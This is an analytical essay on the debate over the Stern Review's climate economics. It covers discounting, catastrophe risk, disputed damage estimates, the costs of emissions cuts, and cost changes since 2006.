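Weitzman kept his advice on the discount rate separate from his argument about catastrophe. Because the right rate is uncertain, he suggested something like 2 to 4 per cent, below the usual 6 or 7. A pound a century away is worth about 14p today at 2 per cent and 2p at 4 per cent, so action would be less urgent than the Review claimed but more urgent than its critics did. Weitzman stressed that these rates did not include any payment for catastrophe insurance.

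Dietz and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that waiting for information would do little harm. The atmosphere was gaining roughly 2.5 ppm CO2e a year, and the rate was rising quickly. Even at a constant rate, twenty years of waiting would use up 50 of the 120 ppm that remained below the Review's upper limit. They also thought that more research might widen the uncertainty about the climate.

Weitzman's own point about delay in the climate system makes his plan riskier. By the time sensors detect a runaway change, the gases already in the air will have committed the world to further warming, and emissions cuts will act too slowly to stop it. His plan therefore depends heavily on geoengineering working at short notice. Even so, research on early warning and emergency measures would be cheap compared with 1 per cent of world GDP, and a government could pay for it while also making the cuts Stern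 wanted.

### The Review team's answer

Dietz and colleagues published their reply between April and June 2007, before Weitzman's article appeared in print. They found his ideas about risk "very interesting" and saw some agreement with their own view that the formal model understated the dangers. But they argued that people who thought the Review was right for the wrong reasons were emphasising risk at the expense of ethics, and that the case for strong action needed both.

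They tested this by running PAGE2002 with two sets of ethical values, first with a best guess for every uncertain input and then with the full range for each. The table gives the loss from warming as a permanent percentage cut in consumption.

| Ethical values | Best guesses only | Full range of values |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1.5%, η = 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| δ = 0.1%, η = 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |

Adding risk alone raises the loss by only half a percentage point, while changing the ethics alone raises it by about 3 points. Making both changes raises it by more than 10 points because they reinforce each other.

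This is convincing about PAGE2002, but it does not address Weitzman's main claim. Every uncertain input in the model has an upper limit, so the runs include no catastrophe on the scale he had in mind. In the table of payments above, risk starts to outweigh conventional discounting only at losses of about 99 per cent. The team's experiment shows that moderate risk justifies early action only when combined with a low discount rate, which Weitzman could accept.

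In another experiment, closer to Weitzman's argument, the team fixed the damage exponent, γ, at different values and raised η from 1 to 2. The higher η cut the estimated loss from 10.4 to 3.3 per cent with γ at 2, but only from 33.3 to 29.1 per cent with γ at 3. Steeper damage makes some runs disastrous, and the higher η gives those runs so much more weight that it nearly cancels the heavier discounting of richer descendants' losses. Weitzman had predicted this kind of effect, and here it appears in the Review's own model. However, the team seems to have left δ at 0.1 per cent throughout, so the result is a better answer to Dasgupta's call for a higher η than to critics who also wanted a higher δ.

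The team also objected, more basically, that Weitzman and others had treated chapter 6 as the foundation of the Review. The team compared its case with the case for free trade. Most economists believe in free trade because of the theory of comparative advantage and studies of what happened when countries changed their policies, and much less because of computer models that estimate the gains. Likewise, the team wanted readers to look first at the physical risks and ask whether reducing them was worth an insurance premium of about 1 per cent of GDP. This is very close to Weitzman's own argument for catastrophe insurance, but he wanted economists to develop a formal theory of the premium, whereas the team thought a direct comparison of the dangers and the cost was already enough to act on.

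### A question that became a verdict

The best-known summary of Weitzman's article is the phrase "right for the wrong reasons", which he posed as a question in the title of his last section. In the closing lines he left open whether the Review's economic analysis would prove over time to be more wrong or more right and, if it was right, whether its reasons were right as well. He had not endorsed Stern's programme of deep and immediate cuts, and his own plan put off that decision for ten or twenty years.

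Others soon gave the phrase a firmer meaning. Dietz and colleagues called their rejoinder "Right for the Right Reasons" and treated the view that the Review was right for the wrong reasons as an established position among their critics. Three years later, Yohe wrote that most commentators thought the Review was right but seemed to think its reasons were wrong. That was one participant's impression, and he said they agreed only with the modest claim that there is an economic case for some immediate action, which Nordhaus and the other defenders of the climate-policy ramp had accepted from the beginning.

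## Was the evidence on damage chosen selectively?

Stern's team asked readers to judge its case mainly by the physical dangers of warming, such as storms, drought and hunger, and only secondarily by the PAGE2002 model. So errors in the chapters on those dangers matter even if they never affected the model. Several critics said the team had filled these chapters with the most alarming studies it could find.

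### The projection of weather losses

The most disputed claim is that extreme weather could cost 0.5 to 1 per cent of world GDP a year by the middle of the century. McCarthy's newspaper article *Inaction spells a world of floods, drought and economic disaster* printed the passage, including the admission by Stern's team that they had based the range on "simple extrapolations".

Stern's team started from a paper by Robert Muir-Wood, head of research at the consultancy Risk Management Solutions, and several colleagues. Muir-Wood's group collected past losses from weather catastrophes and adjusted them for growth in wealth, population and prices, so that any remaining trend might reflect a change in the weather. Stern's team reported that the adjusted losses had risen by 2 per cent a year since the 1970s.

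The Review explains the next step in a footnote, which *Off Target* (Pielke, 2023) quotes in full. In the decades up to 2005, weather losses had averaged about 0.2 per cent of world GDP a year. For the lower bound, the team let this share grow by 2 per cent a year. For the upper bound, they raised the rate to 3 per cent in 2015, 4 per cent in 2025, 5 per cent in 2035 and 6 per cent in 2045. Compounding these rates to 2050 gives 0.49 and 1.06 per cent, so the arithmetic is right. The team called the results "likely underestimates" because they left out small events, indirect costs, and all of Africa and South America.

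Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who studies disaster losses, commissioned the Muir-Wood paper for a workshop in 2006. In a journal article the following year, he argued that the Review overestimated the future cost of extreme weather in rich countries by a factor of about ten. He also thought the team had confused a sensitivity analysis, which shows what would follow if an assumption held, with a projection of what will happen. In a press report that Pielke (2010) reproduces, Muir-Wood also accused Stern of "going far beyond what was an acceptable extrapolation of the evidence". Stern's spokesman replied that Muir-Wood "may have been deceived by his own observations", which does not answer the accusation.

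The objection is largely right. Muir-Wood's group found no significant trend over their full record, from 1950 to 2005. The rise appears only if the analysis starts in 1970, and the record ends in the year of Hurricane Katrina. Their paper also contains no projections, so the accelerating growth rates behind the upper bound were the Stern team's own guess.

Two of Pielke's further charges are weaker. One, made in *Bad Science, Big Consequences*, is that the team changed a 1 per cent trend to 2 per cent. But the sentence he quotes reports a "positive coefficient for (i.e. increase in) global losses at 1%", which most likely means that the trend was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The IPCC's 2007 report, summarising the same paper, also gave the trend as 2 per cent a year.

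Pielke also claimed that misuse of this paper accounted for up to 40 per cent of the Review's estimate of the global cost of climate change. Dietz and colleagues had already said that critics were wrong to think the team had added extreme weather damage to the model's results. If they were right, a lower projection would not change the range of 5 to 20 per cent, but it would still weaken the evidence on physical dangers.

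### The forecast after twenty years

On the Review's twentieth anniversary, *Many Happy Returns* (Rotter, 2026), an article on a climate-sceptic website, compared weather losses of 0.18 per cent of world GDP in 2025 with a projected 0.41 per cent. It put the total shortfall in losses over twenty years at $2.8 trillion.

The first figure looks sound. Pielke uses data from Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, to put losses in 2025 at about $200 billion. World output was roughly $115 trillion, so losses were between 0.17 and 0.18 per cent of output. According to Pielke, Stern's team also took their starting figure from Munich Re's records, so both figures measure the same thing.

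The second figure is too high. The next table compares the numbers critics have attributed to the Review with the results of applying the growth rates in the Review's footnote to a starting loss of 0.2 per cent. All figures are percentages of world GDP.

| Year | Review's lower path | Review's upper path | Critics' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.25 | 0.25 | over 0.6 (Pielke, in 2016) |
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.30 | about 0.35 (Pielke, in 2023) |
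| 2025 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 (Rotter, in 2026) |
| 2050 | 0.49 | 1.06 | |

A path that grows steadily at 3.6 per cent a year, from 0.2 per cent in 2005 to 1 per cent in 2050, produces a figure of 0.41 per cent. The team's upper path instead rises slowly at first, with most of the increase after 2025. Starting from 0.25 per cent would also produce 0.41, but the Review's starting figure was about 0.2.

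Pielke's claim in 2016 was much less accurate. Rabett (2016), a pseudonymous blogger, disputed it in *The Credulous Bunny Takes a Look*, pointing out that the range of 0.5 to 1 per cent in the Review's summary refers to the middle of the century.

Rotter's total of $2.8 trillion is also hard to reconcile with Pielke's. Pielke estimated a cumulative shortfall of about $1 trillion up to 2022, and his 2025 figures imply a shortfall of about $300 billion that year. Three more years at that rate would bring his total to about $2 trillion.

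The Review's projections still look too high on a fair comparison. Its projected losses for 2025 are 65 to 80 per cent above the actual loss, while Rotter's benchmark is more than double the actual loss. One year is weak evidence, because a single large hurricane can change the total, but Pielke found that 2017 was the only year between 2006 and 2022 when losses exceeded the projection. His version of the projection was somewhat too high, so a corrected one might add a few more such years, but losses should exceed an accurate forecast about half the time. To reach even the lower bound in 2050, weather losses would now have to grow about 4 per cent a year faster than the economy.

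Warming may still have increased losses, while better flood defences, building codes and storm warnings reduced them. Losses as a share of GDP reflect only the net result. But the team forecast that net result, and so far the forecast has been wrong.

### The hurricane error

A table in the same chapter of the Review mistakenly put the future cost of hurricanes in the United States at 1.3 per cent of GDP. That is ten times the figure in work by Nordhaus that the team cited elsewhere, in which 2 to 3°C of warming raised hurricane losses from 0.06 to 0.13 per cent. In an economy of about $13 trillion, the table's figure comes to about $170 billion a year, compared with $17 billion for Nordhaus's.

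Pielke pointed out the discrepancy in his 2007 article. The Treasury's FAQ page confirmed that 0.13 per cent was correct and promised a list of errata. In January 2010, *What a Tangled Web We Weave* (Pielke, 2010) reported that the table in the online edition had been corrected without a note, and that Pielke knew of no errata page.

Pielke's second observation is that, once the decimal point is corrected, the losses listed for the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe fall far short of the 1 per cent of GDP that the team projected for rich countries from the Muir-Wood trend. The chapter therefore contained two widely different estimates of the same thing, and the misprint helped to hide the difference. This is more damaging than the misprint itself, which is not evidence of selective reading.

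### Displaced people, water and crops

Stern's team wrote that by mid-century 200 million people might have to leave their homes permanently because of rising seas, floods and drought. The number came from Norman Myers, a British ecologist, who had estimated how many people lived in places that climate change would put at risk. The team acknowledged that nobody had tested the estimate rigorously but thought it consistent with their other evidence.

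Migration researchers objected that people at risk do not always move. Many poor people cannot afford to leave, and others go a short distance and return. Myers conceded that his estimate had required "heroic extrapolations". In 2021 the World Bank projected that 44 to 216 million people in six regions of the developing world might move within their own countries by 2050. The Review's figure is near the top of that range, although the Bank did not count people who cross borders. The evidence for the figure was too weak to include it in a summary without a warning, but later work has not shown it to be absurd. The figure did not affect the Review's loss estimates, which leave out migration.

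For water, the Stern Review relied on the British hydrologist Nigel Arnell and said that 1 to 4 billion people could face growing shortages. It also said that 1 to 5 billion people, mostly in South and East Asia, might receive more water, because warming brings more rain to some places. The Review explained that much of this water would fall in the wet season, when it could cause floods, and would help in the dry months only if governments built storage. The American policy analyst Indur Goklany used Arnell's results to argue that warming would reduce the total number of people short of water. The timing of the extra rain is a good reason not to subtract the people who gain water from those who lose it, but a reader who saw only the number who lose it would get a one-sided picture.

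The hunger estimates depend on how much extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. The Stern Review said that 3°C of warming could put another 250 to 550 million people at risk of hunger if this effect is weak. The same crop models give a much smaller increase if it is strong. The team preferred the more pessimistic assumption, but they stated that the estimate depended on it and explained that experiments in open fields had found about half the benefit suggested by earlier experiments in enclosures.

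### Did the team always choose the worst case?

Tol, whose work the Review cited 63 times, made the general charge of selective evidence most bluntly. He said in an interview for *Running the rule over Stern's numbers*, a BBC investigation (Cox and Vadon, 2007), that Stern "consistently picks the most pessimistic for every choice that one can make".

The model did not rely on selectively chosen evidence of damage. For instance, the most likely value of its damage exponent was near the bottom of the range, and adaptation removed most market damage in rich countries. However, the team's assumptions about population and the future vulnerability of poor countries lean towards pessimism.

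Tol and Yohe made a more careful argument in *A Review of the Stern Review*. They found it surprising that Stern's team, which had only reviewed existing estimates of damage, reached totals so far outside the range of the published literature. Dietz and colleagues answered by plotting damage against temperature, before any discounting or allowance for risk, for PAGE2002 and three other leading models, those of Mendelsohn, Nordhaus and Tol, and PAGE2002 lay near the middle. Mendelsohn's model included only a handful of market sectors and Tol's only gradual change, while Nordhaus's and PAGE2002 allowed for abrupt shifts in the climate.

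The two positions are compatible. The Review's raw damage estimates were ordinary, and its totals were high because of how the team added them up. Tol and Yohe's explanations for the high totals, such as counting risk twice, are all about method.

Nordhaus also attributed the Review's results mainly to its method. Ackerman quotes him as saying that the Review's "radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting". Unless other differences between the models cancelled out, high damage estimates can explain at most the factor of two left unexplained by his DICE runs.

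Some climate scientists had different doubts. Mike Hulme, then director of the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research, told the BBC that a "credibility gap" had opened between what the British public believed and what scientists thought. He expected the IPCC's next report to leave out tipping points and a 5-metre rise in sea level. Stern replied that the IPCC worked by consensus and had to be cautious, whereas his team was studying the economics of risk. Economists have good reason to examine unlikely dangers that a consensus report omits. The team's main temperature forecast was less extreme than Hulme's remarks might suggest. The BBC reported it as 2 to 3°C of warming by 2050. At the recent rate of about 0.27°C a decade, the world will be roughly 2°C warmer than before industrialisation by then, at the bottom of that range.

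Tol and Yohe, who also favoured early emissions cuts, warned that the Review's exaggerations would let opponents of climate policy focus on its errors instead of its more important messages, as Rotter's anniversary article later did.

### Critics who rejected the science

*The Stern Review: A Dual Critique* (2006) is part of a different dispute. David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, organised it as two papers. Robert Carter, Richard Lindzen and three co-authors wrote the one on science. Ian Byatt and nine others, including the former Chancellor Nigel Lawson, wrote the one on economics.

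Carter's group also accused Stern's team of a "selective and biased" treatment of sources, but their charge was much broader than Tol's. They thought the evidence for dangerous climate change was far from overwhelming. They argued that the warming of the late 20th century was similar to a natural warming between 1905 and 1940, and might be due to the sun or to random variation in the oceans. They said satellite and balloon measurements showed a gentle warming trend of 0.1 to 0.2°C a decade, with no sign of acceleration. They objected, too, that Stern's team had relied heavily on one institution, the Hadley Centre.

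Dietz and colleagues replied that eleven of the twelve warmest years since 1850 had occurred between 1995 and 2006, and that climate models could reproduce the warming only when they included human emissions. They also pointed out that Carter's group contradicted itself by accusing the Review of ignoring uncertainty while seeming certain that the risk was negligible. If scientists really understand the climate poorly, severe warming is harder to rule out. Warming since then counts against Carter's group, as the world has warmed by about another half a degree and the rate has increased.

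Byatt's group made some criticisms that do not depend on rejecting the science. They thought the Review underrated people's ability to adapt, overstated the exposure of rich economies, and paid too little attention to observations compared with models. Dietz and colleagues replied that the Review devoted a whole part to adaptation, and that warming of 5°C would take the world beyond anything in the observational record. Their reply about observations is convincing for the distant future, but Byatt's group had a point about weather losses in the coming decades, for which good records existed.

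### The lack of outside review

Nordhaus complained that the British government had skipped peer review. Journals normally ask independent specialists to look for errors in a paper before publishing it, and the authors have to respond. His complaint overlapped with doubts about the Review's independence. Spash (2007), an ecological economist who thought the Review too conventional, denied that a report commissioned by the government was an independent review. Carter and Byatt's groups also noted that officials had written most of it and that Blair and Brown had both spoken at its launch.

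The team took written submissions and commissioned papers from outside experts, but neither is a substitute for asking a critic to check the finished text. Referees might well have caught the problem in the hurricane table, and would almost certainly have asked the team to test its discounting assumptions, which it did only in the postscript.

Pielke (2010) reproduces a press report that Stern's team removed several claims before Cambridge University Press printed the book in January 2007, including one that stronger typhoons had struck north-west Australia over the previous 30 years. Stern's spokesman said the team could not find the scientific references. He added that the changes affected no other part of the analysis and that a few errors were unsurprising in 700 pages. That explanation is reasonable, but the government also changed the online version without announcing it.

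Carter's group called peer review in climate science "too inbred and insufficiently thorough to serve any audit purpose" and wanted a stricter process. Dietz and colleagues thought critics had exaggerated the importance of such procedural complaints.

Journal referees missed an error in one of Tol's own papers, but the journal published a formal correction notice that anyone can find. In the paper, a survey of damage estimates published in 2013, Tol reported that Hope had found a benefit of 0.9 per cent of GDP from 2.5°C of warming, when Hope had found a loss of that size. LSE, whose climate institute Stern chairs, drew attention to the correction. The Treasury had promised its readers the same kind of notice.

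### Damage estimates since the Review

Later researchers have mostly studied how a region's economy performs in unusually hot years and used the results to project the effect of future warming. Their estimates differ even more than those available to Stern.

In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published a study in *Nature* of more than 1,600 regions. They concluded that past emissions and the inertia of the economy had already committed the world to an income loss of 19 per cent by about 2050. Other economists then found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had distorted the results, a flaw the journal's referees had missed. Leaving Uzbekistan out reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 per cent. Kotz and his colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. Their revised analysis gave a loss of about 17 per cent by mid-century,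 with a wider margin of error.

In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used changes in global temperature, which go along with extreme weather in many places at once, instead of local temperatures. They estimated that one extra degree lowers world GDP by 12 per cent and put the social cost of carbon above $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A later version raised the estimated long-run loss to more than 20 per cent. For comparison, Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss from 3°C of warming at 3.1 per cent. The main weakness of the new method is that there is only one global temperature figure per year, so in a few decades of data, temperature changes can easily coincide by chance with recessions or oil shocks.

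Smaller refinements can also change damage estimates. In November 2026, *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, showed that economists usually raise every day's temperature by the same amount, although some seasons are warming faster than others. Correcting this across 1,659 regions lowers projected annual growth in mid-century by a further 0.05 percentage points and adds about 16 per cent to the estimated damage.

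*Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK*, a 2026 publication from the institute Stern chairs, describes existing estimates as "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain". A government commissioning a new review today could cite respectable economists for a loss of either 3 per cent or more than 30 per cent from 3°C of warming. The choice of studies would affect the new review's conclusions far more than it affected Stern's.

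## Comparing the cost of action with the cost of inaction

However large the damage from climate change, a policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more damage than it costs. The Stern Review estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases near 550 ppm CO2e would cost about 1 per cent of world GDP a year by 2050, and compared this with losses of 5 to 20 per cent from inaction. These figures measure different things, although the gap between them looks too wide for any reasonable correction to close.

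### Two routes to 1 per cent

Dennis Anderson, an energy specialist at Imperial College London, made the first estimate for the Review. He assembled a mix of low-carbon options, including wind, solar and nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture, that would cut emissions far enough. He then added up the differences in cost between each option and the fossil fuel it would replace. Since nobody could know future fuel prices or how fast the technologies would improve, he repeated the calculation many times with randomly drawn costs. The average for 2050 was 1 per cent of GDP, with a range from −1 to 3.5 per cent. A negative cost means that fossil fuels have become so expensive that replacing them saves money.

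His central estimates were as follows.

| Year | Average cost per tonne of CO2 | Tonnes cut (billions) | Total cost a year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $61 | 2.2 | $134 billion | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $33 | 10.7 | $349 billion | 0.7% |
| 2050 | $22 | 42.6 | $930 billion | 1.0% |

The cost per tonne falls by nearly two-thirds as technologies improve, but the world cuts 19 times as many tonnes, so the total rises.

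For its second estimate, the Stern Review surveyed macroeconomic models, which trace the effects of a carbon price through the economy as firms and households change what they buy. Across a variety of targets, most of these models gave results for 2050 between a gain of 2 per cent of GDP and a loss of 5 per cent. The Review's overall estimate was a loss of 1 per cent, give or take 3 percentage points.

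Dietz and colleagues offered a rough check. Primary energy costs most rich countries 3 to 4 per cent of GDP, so if it became 25 per cent more expensive, the extra cost would be at most 1 per cent of GDP. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that clean energy will cost at most 25 per cent more, and the two sides disagreed mainly about that.

### A yearly cost against losses over centuries

The 1 per cent cost of action lowers the level of income but not its growth rate. With consumption per head growing at 1.3 per cent a year, people reach any given standard of living about nine months later. The damage figures are balanced growth equivalents, which express centuries of uncertain losses as one constant percentage. If action costs 1 per cent every year for ever, its balanced growth equivalent is also 1 per cent, so the two figures can be compared directly.

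The Review's cost estimates stop at 2050, however, while its damages run to 2200 and beyond. Tol and Yohe called this "simply wrong", because a very low δ gives enormous weight to what happens after 2050. Under the simplified method from the discussion of the balanced growth equivalent, with δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, only about 5 per cent of the total weight falls in the first fifty years. The table gives the constant yearly cost equivalent to each of several possible cost paths. The last two paths use averages that Tol and Yohe took from EMF21, a model comparison run by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum.

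| Path of costs | Constant equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1% until 2100, then nothing | 0.1% |
| 1% for ever | 1.0% |
| Rising to 1.4% in 2050 and 4.8% in 2100, then constant (all gases) | 4.5% |
| Rising to 2.2% in 2050 and 6.4% in 2100, then constant (CO2 only) | 6.0% |

The cost of action ranges from almost nothing on the cheapest path to more than the Review's lowest damage figure of 5 per cent on the most expensive. Even the most expensive path costs much less than the 10.9 per cent for the full list of damages. The comparison therefore depends on a guess about energy technology in the 22nd century, just as the damage estimate depends on a guess about losses after 2200.

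Dietz and colleagues acknowledged that projections for 2100 diverge, with some falling and others rising sharply, but thought 1 per cent a reasonable long-run figure. They also argued that a government can stop cutting emissions if the cuts prove too expensive, but nobody can easily remove the gases once they are in the air. This is a good reason to start cutting, but it gives less support to the ratio of 1 to between 5 and 20, which assumes that the world keeps paying for the cuts.

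Tol and Yohe also complained that this ratio did not show the uncertainty. Dividing the lowest damage they found in the Review, 0.3 per cent of GDP, by the highest cost, 3.5 per cent, gives benefits of 9 per cent of the costs. If the costs are zero or below, the ratio is infinite. Both extremes are improbable, and a policy chosen on average welfare should not rest on either. But the Review's summary gave readers little idea of how wide the range was.

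### Why passing the test is not enough

Emissions cuts only slow warming, so the benefit of a policy is only the damage it prevents. Tol and Yohe pointed out that the Review's comparison treats all the damage as avoidable. The correction is small on the Review's own figures. Dietz and colleagues estimated that stabilising between 450 and 550 ppm would remove more than 90 per cent of the loss, so at least 9.8 of the 10.9 percentage points would count as a benefit. That share is surprisingly high, since the team regarded 550 ppm as risky. It is high because most of the damage in the model occurs at much higher temperatures.

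Tol and Yohe's other, more serious point about method is that a policy can have benefits far above its costs and still be the wrong choice, because a different policy might do better. Suppose a government is choosing between two levels of emissions cuts, with all figures given as constant percentages of GDP.

| Policy | Cost | Damage that remains | Cost plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 10 | 10 |
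| Mild cuts | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Deep cuts | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose deep emissions cuts cost 4 and prevent damage of 9, while mild cuts cost 1 and prevent damage of 7. Both are better than doing nothing, but mild cuts leave society better off than deep cuts, because moving from mild to deep costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more in damage. To find the best policy, the government has to compare the cost of removing each extra tonne of emissions with the damage that tonne would do, and keep cutting until the two are equal.

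A defender of the climate-policy ramp can therefore accept every figure in the Review's headline comparison and still reject its programme. But if deep cuts in the example cost 2 instead of 4, they would be the better choice, and a government that made only mild cuts would be doing too little.

The Stern Review does make a marginal comparison, in chapter 13. It puts the social cost of carbon at $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide under business as usual. On a path towards 450 to 550 ppm, the figure would start at only $25 to $30, because an extra tonne does less harm in a world that will warm less. The large gap between $85 and the cost of the cheapest cuts is a good reason to start cutting emissions, but it doesn't show how far to cut; the lower figure is the relevant one for choosing a target.

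On this basis, Dietz and colleagues said that if the world was heading above 550 ppm, removing another tonne would probably be worth more than it cost. Below 450 ppm it would probably be worth less, since companies would have to scrap working equipment early and buy technologies that were still expensive. This is the right kind of argument, but it leaves a wide range of possible targets. They said emissions in 2050 would have to be about 30 per cent lower for 550 ppm and up to 70 per cent lower for 450 ppm.

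### Did the target match the estimates?

Tol and Yohe thought that, given its own estimates, the Review should have recommended a stricter target. Its damage estimates were higher than those of earlier studies and its estimates of the cost of cutting emissions were lower, which both justify deeper cuts. They said its limit of 550 ppm was the one the British government had already adopted on the advice of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 2000. They added that the European Commission had proposed a stricter target in 2005, even though its damage estimates were only about an eighth as large as Stern's. VoxEU's *Climate policy targets revisited* likewise notes that Stern's target did not follow from a benefit-cost analysis.

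The comparison with British policy is weak because the Royal Commission's limit of 550 ppm covered only carbon dioxide. Stern's team also counted other greenhouse gases, which makes the same number a tighter limit. The main criticism still holds, because the team never calculated the level of emissions cuts that would give the highest welfare in PAGE2002. Since the model predicts average losses of 10.9 per cent, that calculation would have been very unlikely to support stopping at the upper end of the team's range.

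Part of the dispute came from a confusion between average and marginal costs. Tol and Yohe took Anderson's figures to mean that the marginal cost of cutting emissions would fall from $360 per tonne of carbon in 2005 to $96 in 2050 ($98 and $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide). They thought the cheapest plan would start with a lower marginal cost and let it rise, and that under that plan the Review's damage estimates would have justified much deeper cuts. Dietz and colleagues replied that the figures were average costs, and that the marginal cost in Anderson's study rises.

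The average cost of cutting emissions can fall while the marginal cost rises. Suppose a country removes one tonne of emissions this year for $50, so that the average and marginal costs are both $50. Ten years later, better technology lets it remove three tonnes, for $10, $30 and $65. The average cost has fallen to $35, but the marginal cost, which is the cost of the last tonne, has risen to $65.

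In a second exchange, Tol and Yohe represented the cost of emissions cuts with a simple curve in which marginal cost rose with the square of the amount removed and technical progress lowered the cost of every technology at the same steady rate. They calculated that costs would have to fall by a factor of between 10^15 and 10^37 over 45 years to reproduce the Review's estimates. Dietz and colleagues called this an absurd exaggeration. They had assumed ordinary percentage reductions that differed between technologies, and they thought progress came more from investment and experience than from the passage of time. The curve probably describes those technologies poorly if it can match a plain list of their costs only by assuming such large reductions.

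Tol and Yohe nevertheless saw a case for immediate cuts that doesn't require an estimate of damages. Once a government accepts that some level of warming is too dangerous, the world can emit only a limited further amount of greenhouse gas. Every tonne released today then leaves less for later, as with oil drawn from a fixed stock. The cheapest way to stay within the limit is to put a price on emissions from the start and let it rise. Cuts should therefore begin now, but how deep they should be still depends on where the government sets the limit.

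### Was 1 per cent too low?

Many of the critics thought Anderson's estimate of the cost of cutting emissions was too low. The average cost in 2050 across the EMF21 models was more than twice his when they cut only carbon dioxide, but only 1.4 per cent when they could also cut other gases. Tol and Yohe said that Anderson had left out the effect of higher energy prices on economic growth and the cost of replacing power stations before they wore out. They acknowledged that he had also left out a factor that would lower the cost, which is that people use less energy when it becomes more expensive. Weitzman believed the true cost was at least twice as high as Anderson's estimate.

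According to the online encyclopedia article *Stern Review*, Mendelsohn and the Oxford economist Dieter Helm also thought the estimate was probably too low, but a committee of MPs called it "reasonable" in 2008. Anderson (2007) replied in *The Stern Review and the Costs of Climate Change Mitigation* that the critics had misread or seriously misrepresented the Review in several places.

Dietz and colleagues defended Anderson's method as a simple first approximation. He had estimated the cost of one possible route to the target, and a model that selects the cheapest route could not produce a higher estimate. They thought many higher estimates came from models that allowed little innovation or made it too hard to switch between fuels and sectors.

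The Stern team acknowledged that its cost estimate of 1 per cent applied to "a fairly efficient world", in which all countries began early, covered every major gas and made the cuts wherever they were cheapest. The cost would be significantly higher if governments delayed or only some took part. Anyone who doubted that governments would act this way could therefore reject 1 per cent as a forecast and still accept the team's calculation.

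Doubling the cost of action from 1 to 2 per cent does not change the conclusion for someone who shares the Review's ethics. In the simplified example used to examine Weitzman's short calculation, the Review's δ and η gave an equivalent loss of 12 per cent. But with δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2, the loss was only 1.2 per cent, so action is worthwhile at a cost of 1 per cent but not at 2.

In June 2008 Stern raised his estimate of the cost of action to about 2 per cent of GDP. He said that the climate was changing faster than scientists had expected and that the world should now aim to stay below 500 ppm. The estimate rose because the target was stricter, so it is not evidence for the view that 550 ppm would cost twice as much as the Review had estimated. The change is consistent with Tol and Yohe's complaint that the original upper limit was too lax given the damage the Review projected.

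### What happened to costs after 2006

Some clean technologies became cheap far faster than either side had expected. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024, and from onshore wind by about 70 per cent. Battery packs now cost less than a tenth of what they did in 2010. Dietz and colleagues reported in 2007 that the world had 4 gigawatts of solar power and that financial analysts expected the market to grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year for the next few years. Growth of 30 per cent a year until 2024 would have brought capacity to about 450 gigawatts, but it passed 1,800.

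In a 2022 paper, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford examined 2,905 model projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020. The average projection was that costs would fall by 2.6 per cent a year, and none was for a fall of more than 6 per cent a year. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year, which strongly supports the team's view that many models were too pessimistic about innovation. Other technologies in Anderson's mix have done worse. Carbon capture has spread slowly, and new nuclear plants in Europe and the United States have cost far more than planned.

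British official cost estimates have fallen too. In 2008 the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on its emissions targets, expected an 80 per cent cut by 2050 to cost 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in that year. In 2019 it gave the same range for net zero, a much stricter goal. In February 2025 it put the net cost of reaching net zero at about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year on average between 2025 and 2050.

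That is a fifth of Stern's figure, even though the target is harder, but it covers one rich country that had already halved its emissions. It is also the small difference between about £26 billion a year of extra investment and £22 billion a year of savings, mostly on fuel, that the committee expected. If the savings are a quarter smaller, the net cost more than doubles, although it stays below 1 per cent of GDP.

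Critics such as Helm doubt the savings. He has long argued that the price of power from a wind farm leaves out the backup plants, storage and extra power lines needed when the wind drops. The committee includes these costs in its estimates for the electricity system, so the disagreement is about their size. Recent prices give the critics some support. In a government auction in January 2026, offshore wind power in England and Wales sold for about £91 per megawatt-hour, up from a little over £50 in 2022, adjusted for inflation. Higher interest rates and supply costs explain much of the rise, and the new contracts run for longer.

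The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, published a much larger figure in July 2025, estimating that net zero would cost the government about £30 billion a year, or £803 billion by 2050–51. About two-thirds of this is lost tax revenue, mainly fuel duty that drivers of electric cars will no longer pay. Drivers keep the money the Treasury loses, so this part is not a cost to the economy as a whole, though opponents of the policy often quote the full total as the cost to the country. The forecaster also based its work on the Climate Change Committee's pathway, so its estimate is not an independent check on the 0.2 per cent.

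Global models still give higher figures. In 2022 the IPCC reported that keeping warming below 2°C would reduce world GDP in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent, before counting any avoided damage. This range is close to Stern's revised estimate for a similar goal, though many of the models behind the IPCC's range used solar and battery costs that were already out of date.

No one can test the Stern Review's original forecast directly, because governments did not follow the policy it assumed. On the Review's path to 550 ppm, emissions could peak as late as 2020 and then fall by 1 to 2.5 per cent a year. Instead, emissions reached a new record in 2024. Low-carbon technologies are cheaper than Stern's team expected, but the world now has to cut emissions faster to meet the same target.

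## Stern's later case against relying on cost-benefit models

In 2006, Stern's team argued for early climate action using both a model that estimated climate damages and an argument that needed no such estimate. Over the next twenty years, Stern relied more and more on the second approach and became one of the harshest critics of models that estimate damages.

### Setting the limit first

When economists use a model such as DICE to find the policy with the highest discounted welfare, the results include how much warming to accept. In the risk-management approach, people decide this at the start.

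1. Scientists describe what could happen at different concentrations of greenhouse gases, and how likely it is.
2. Governments choose a limit that keeps the chance of the worst outcomes acceptably low, after checking roughly what it would cost.
3. Economists work out the cheapest way to stay within the limit, and the carbon price that would achieve it.

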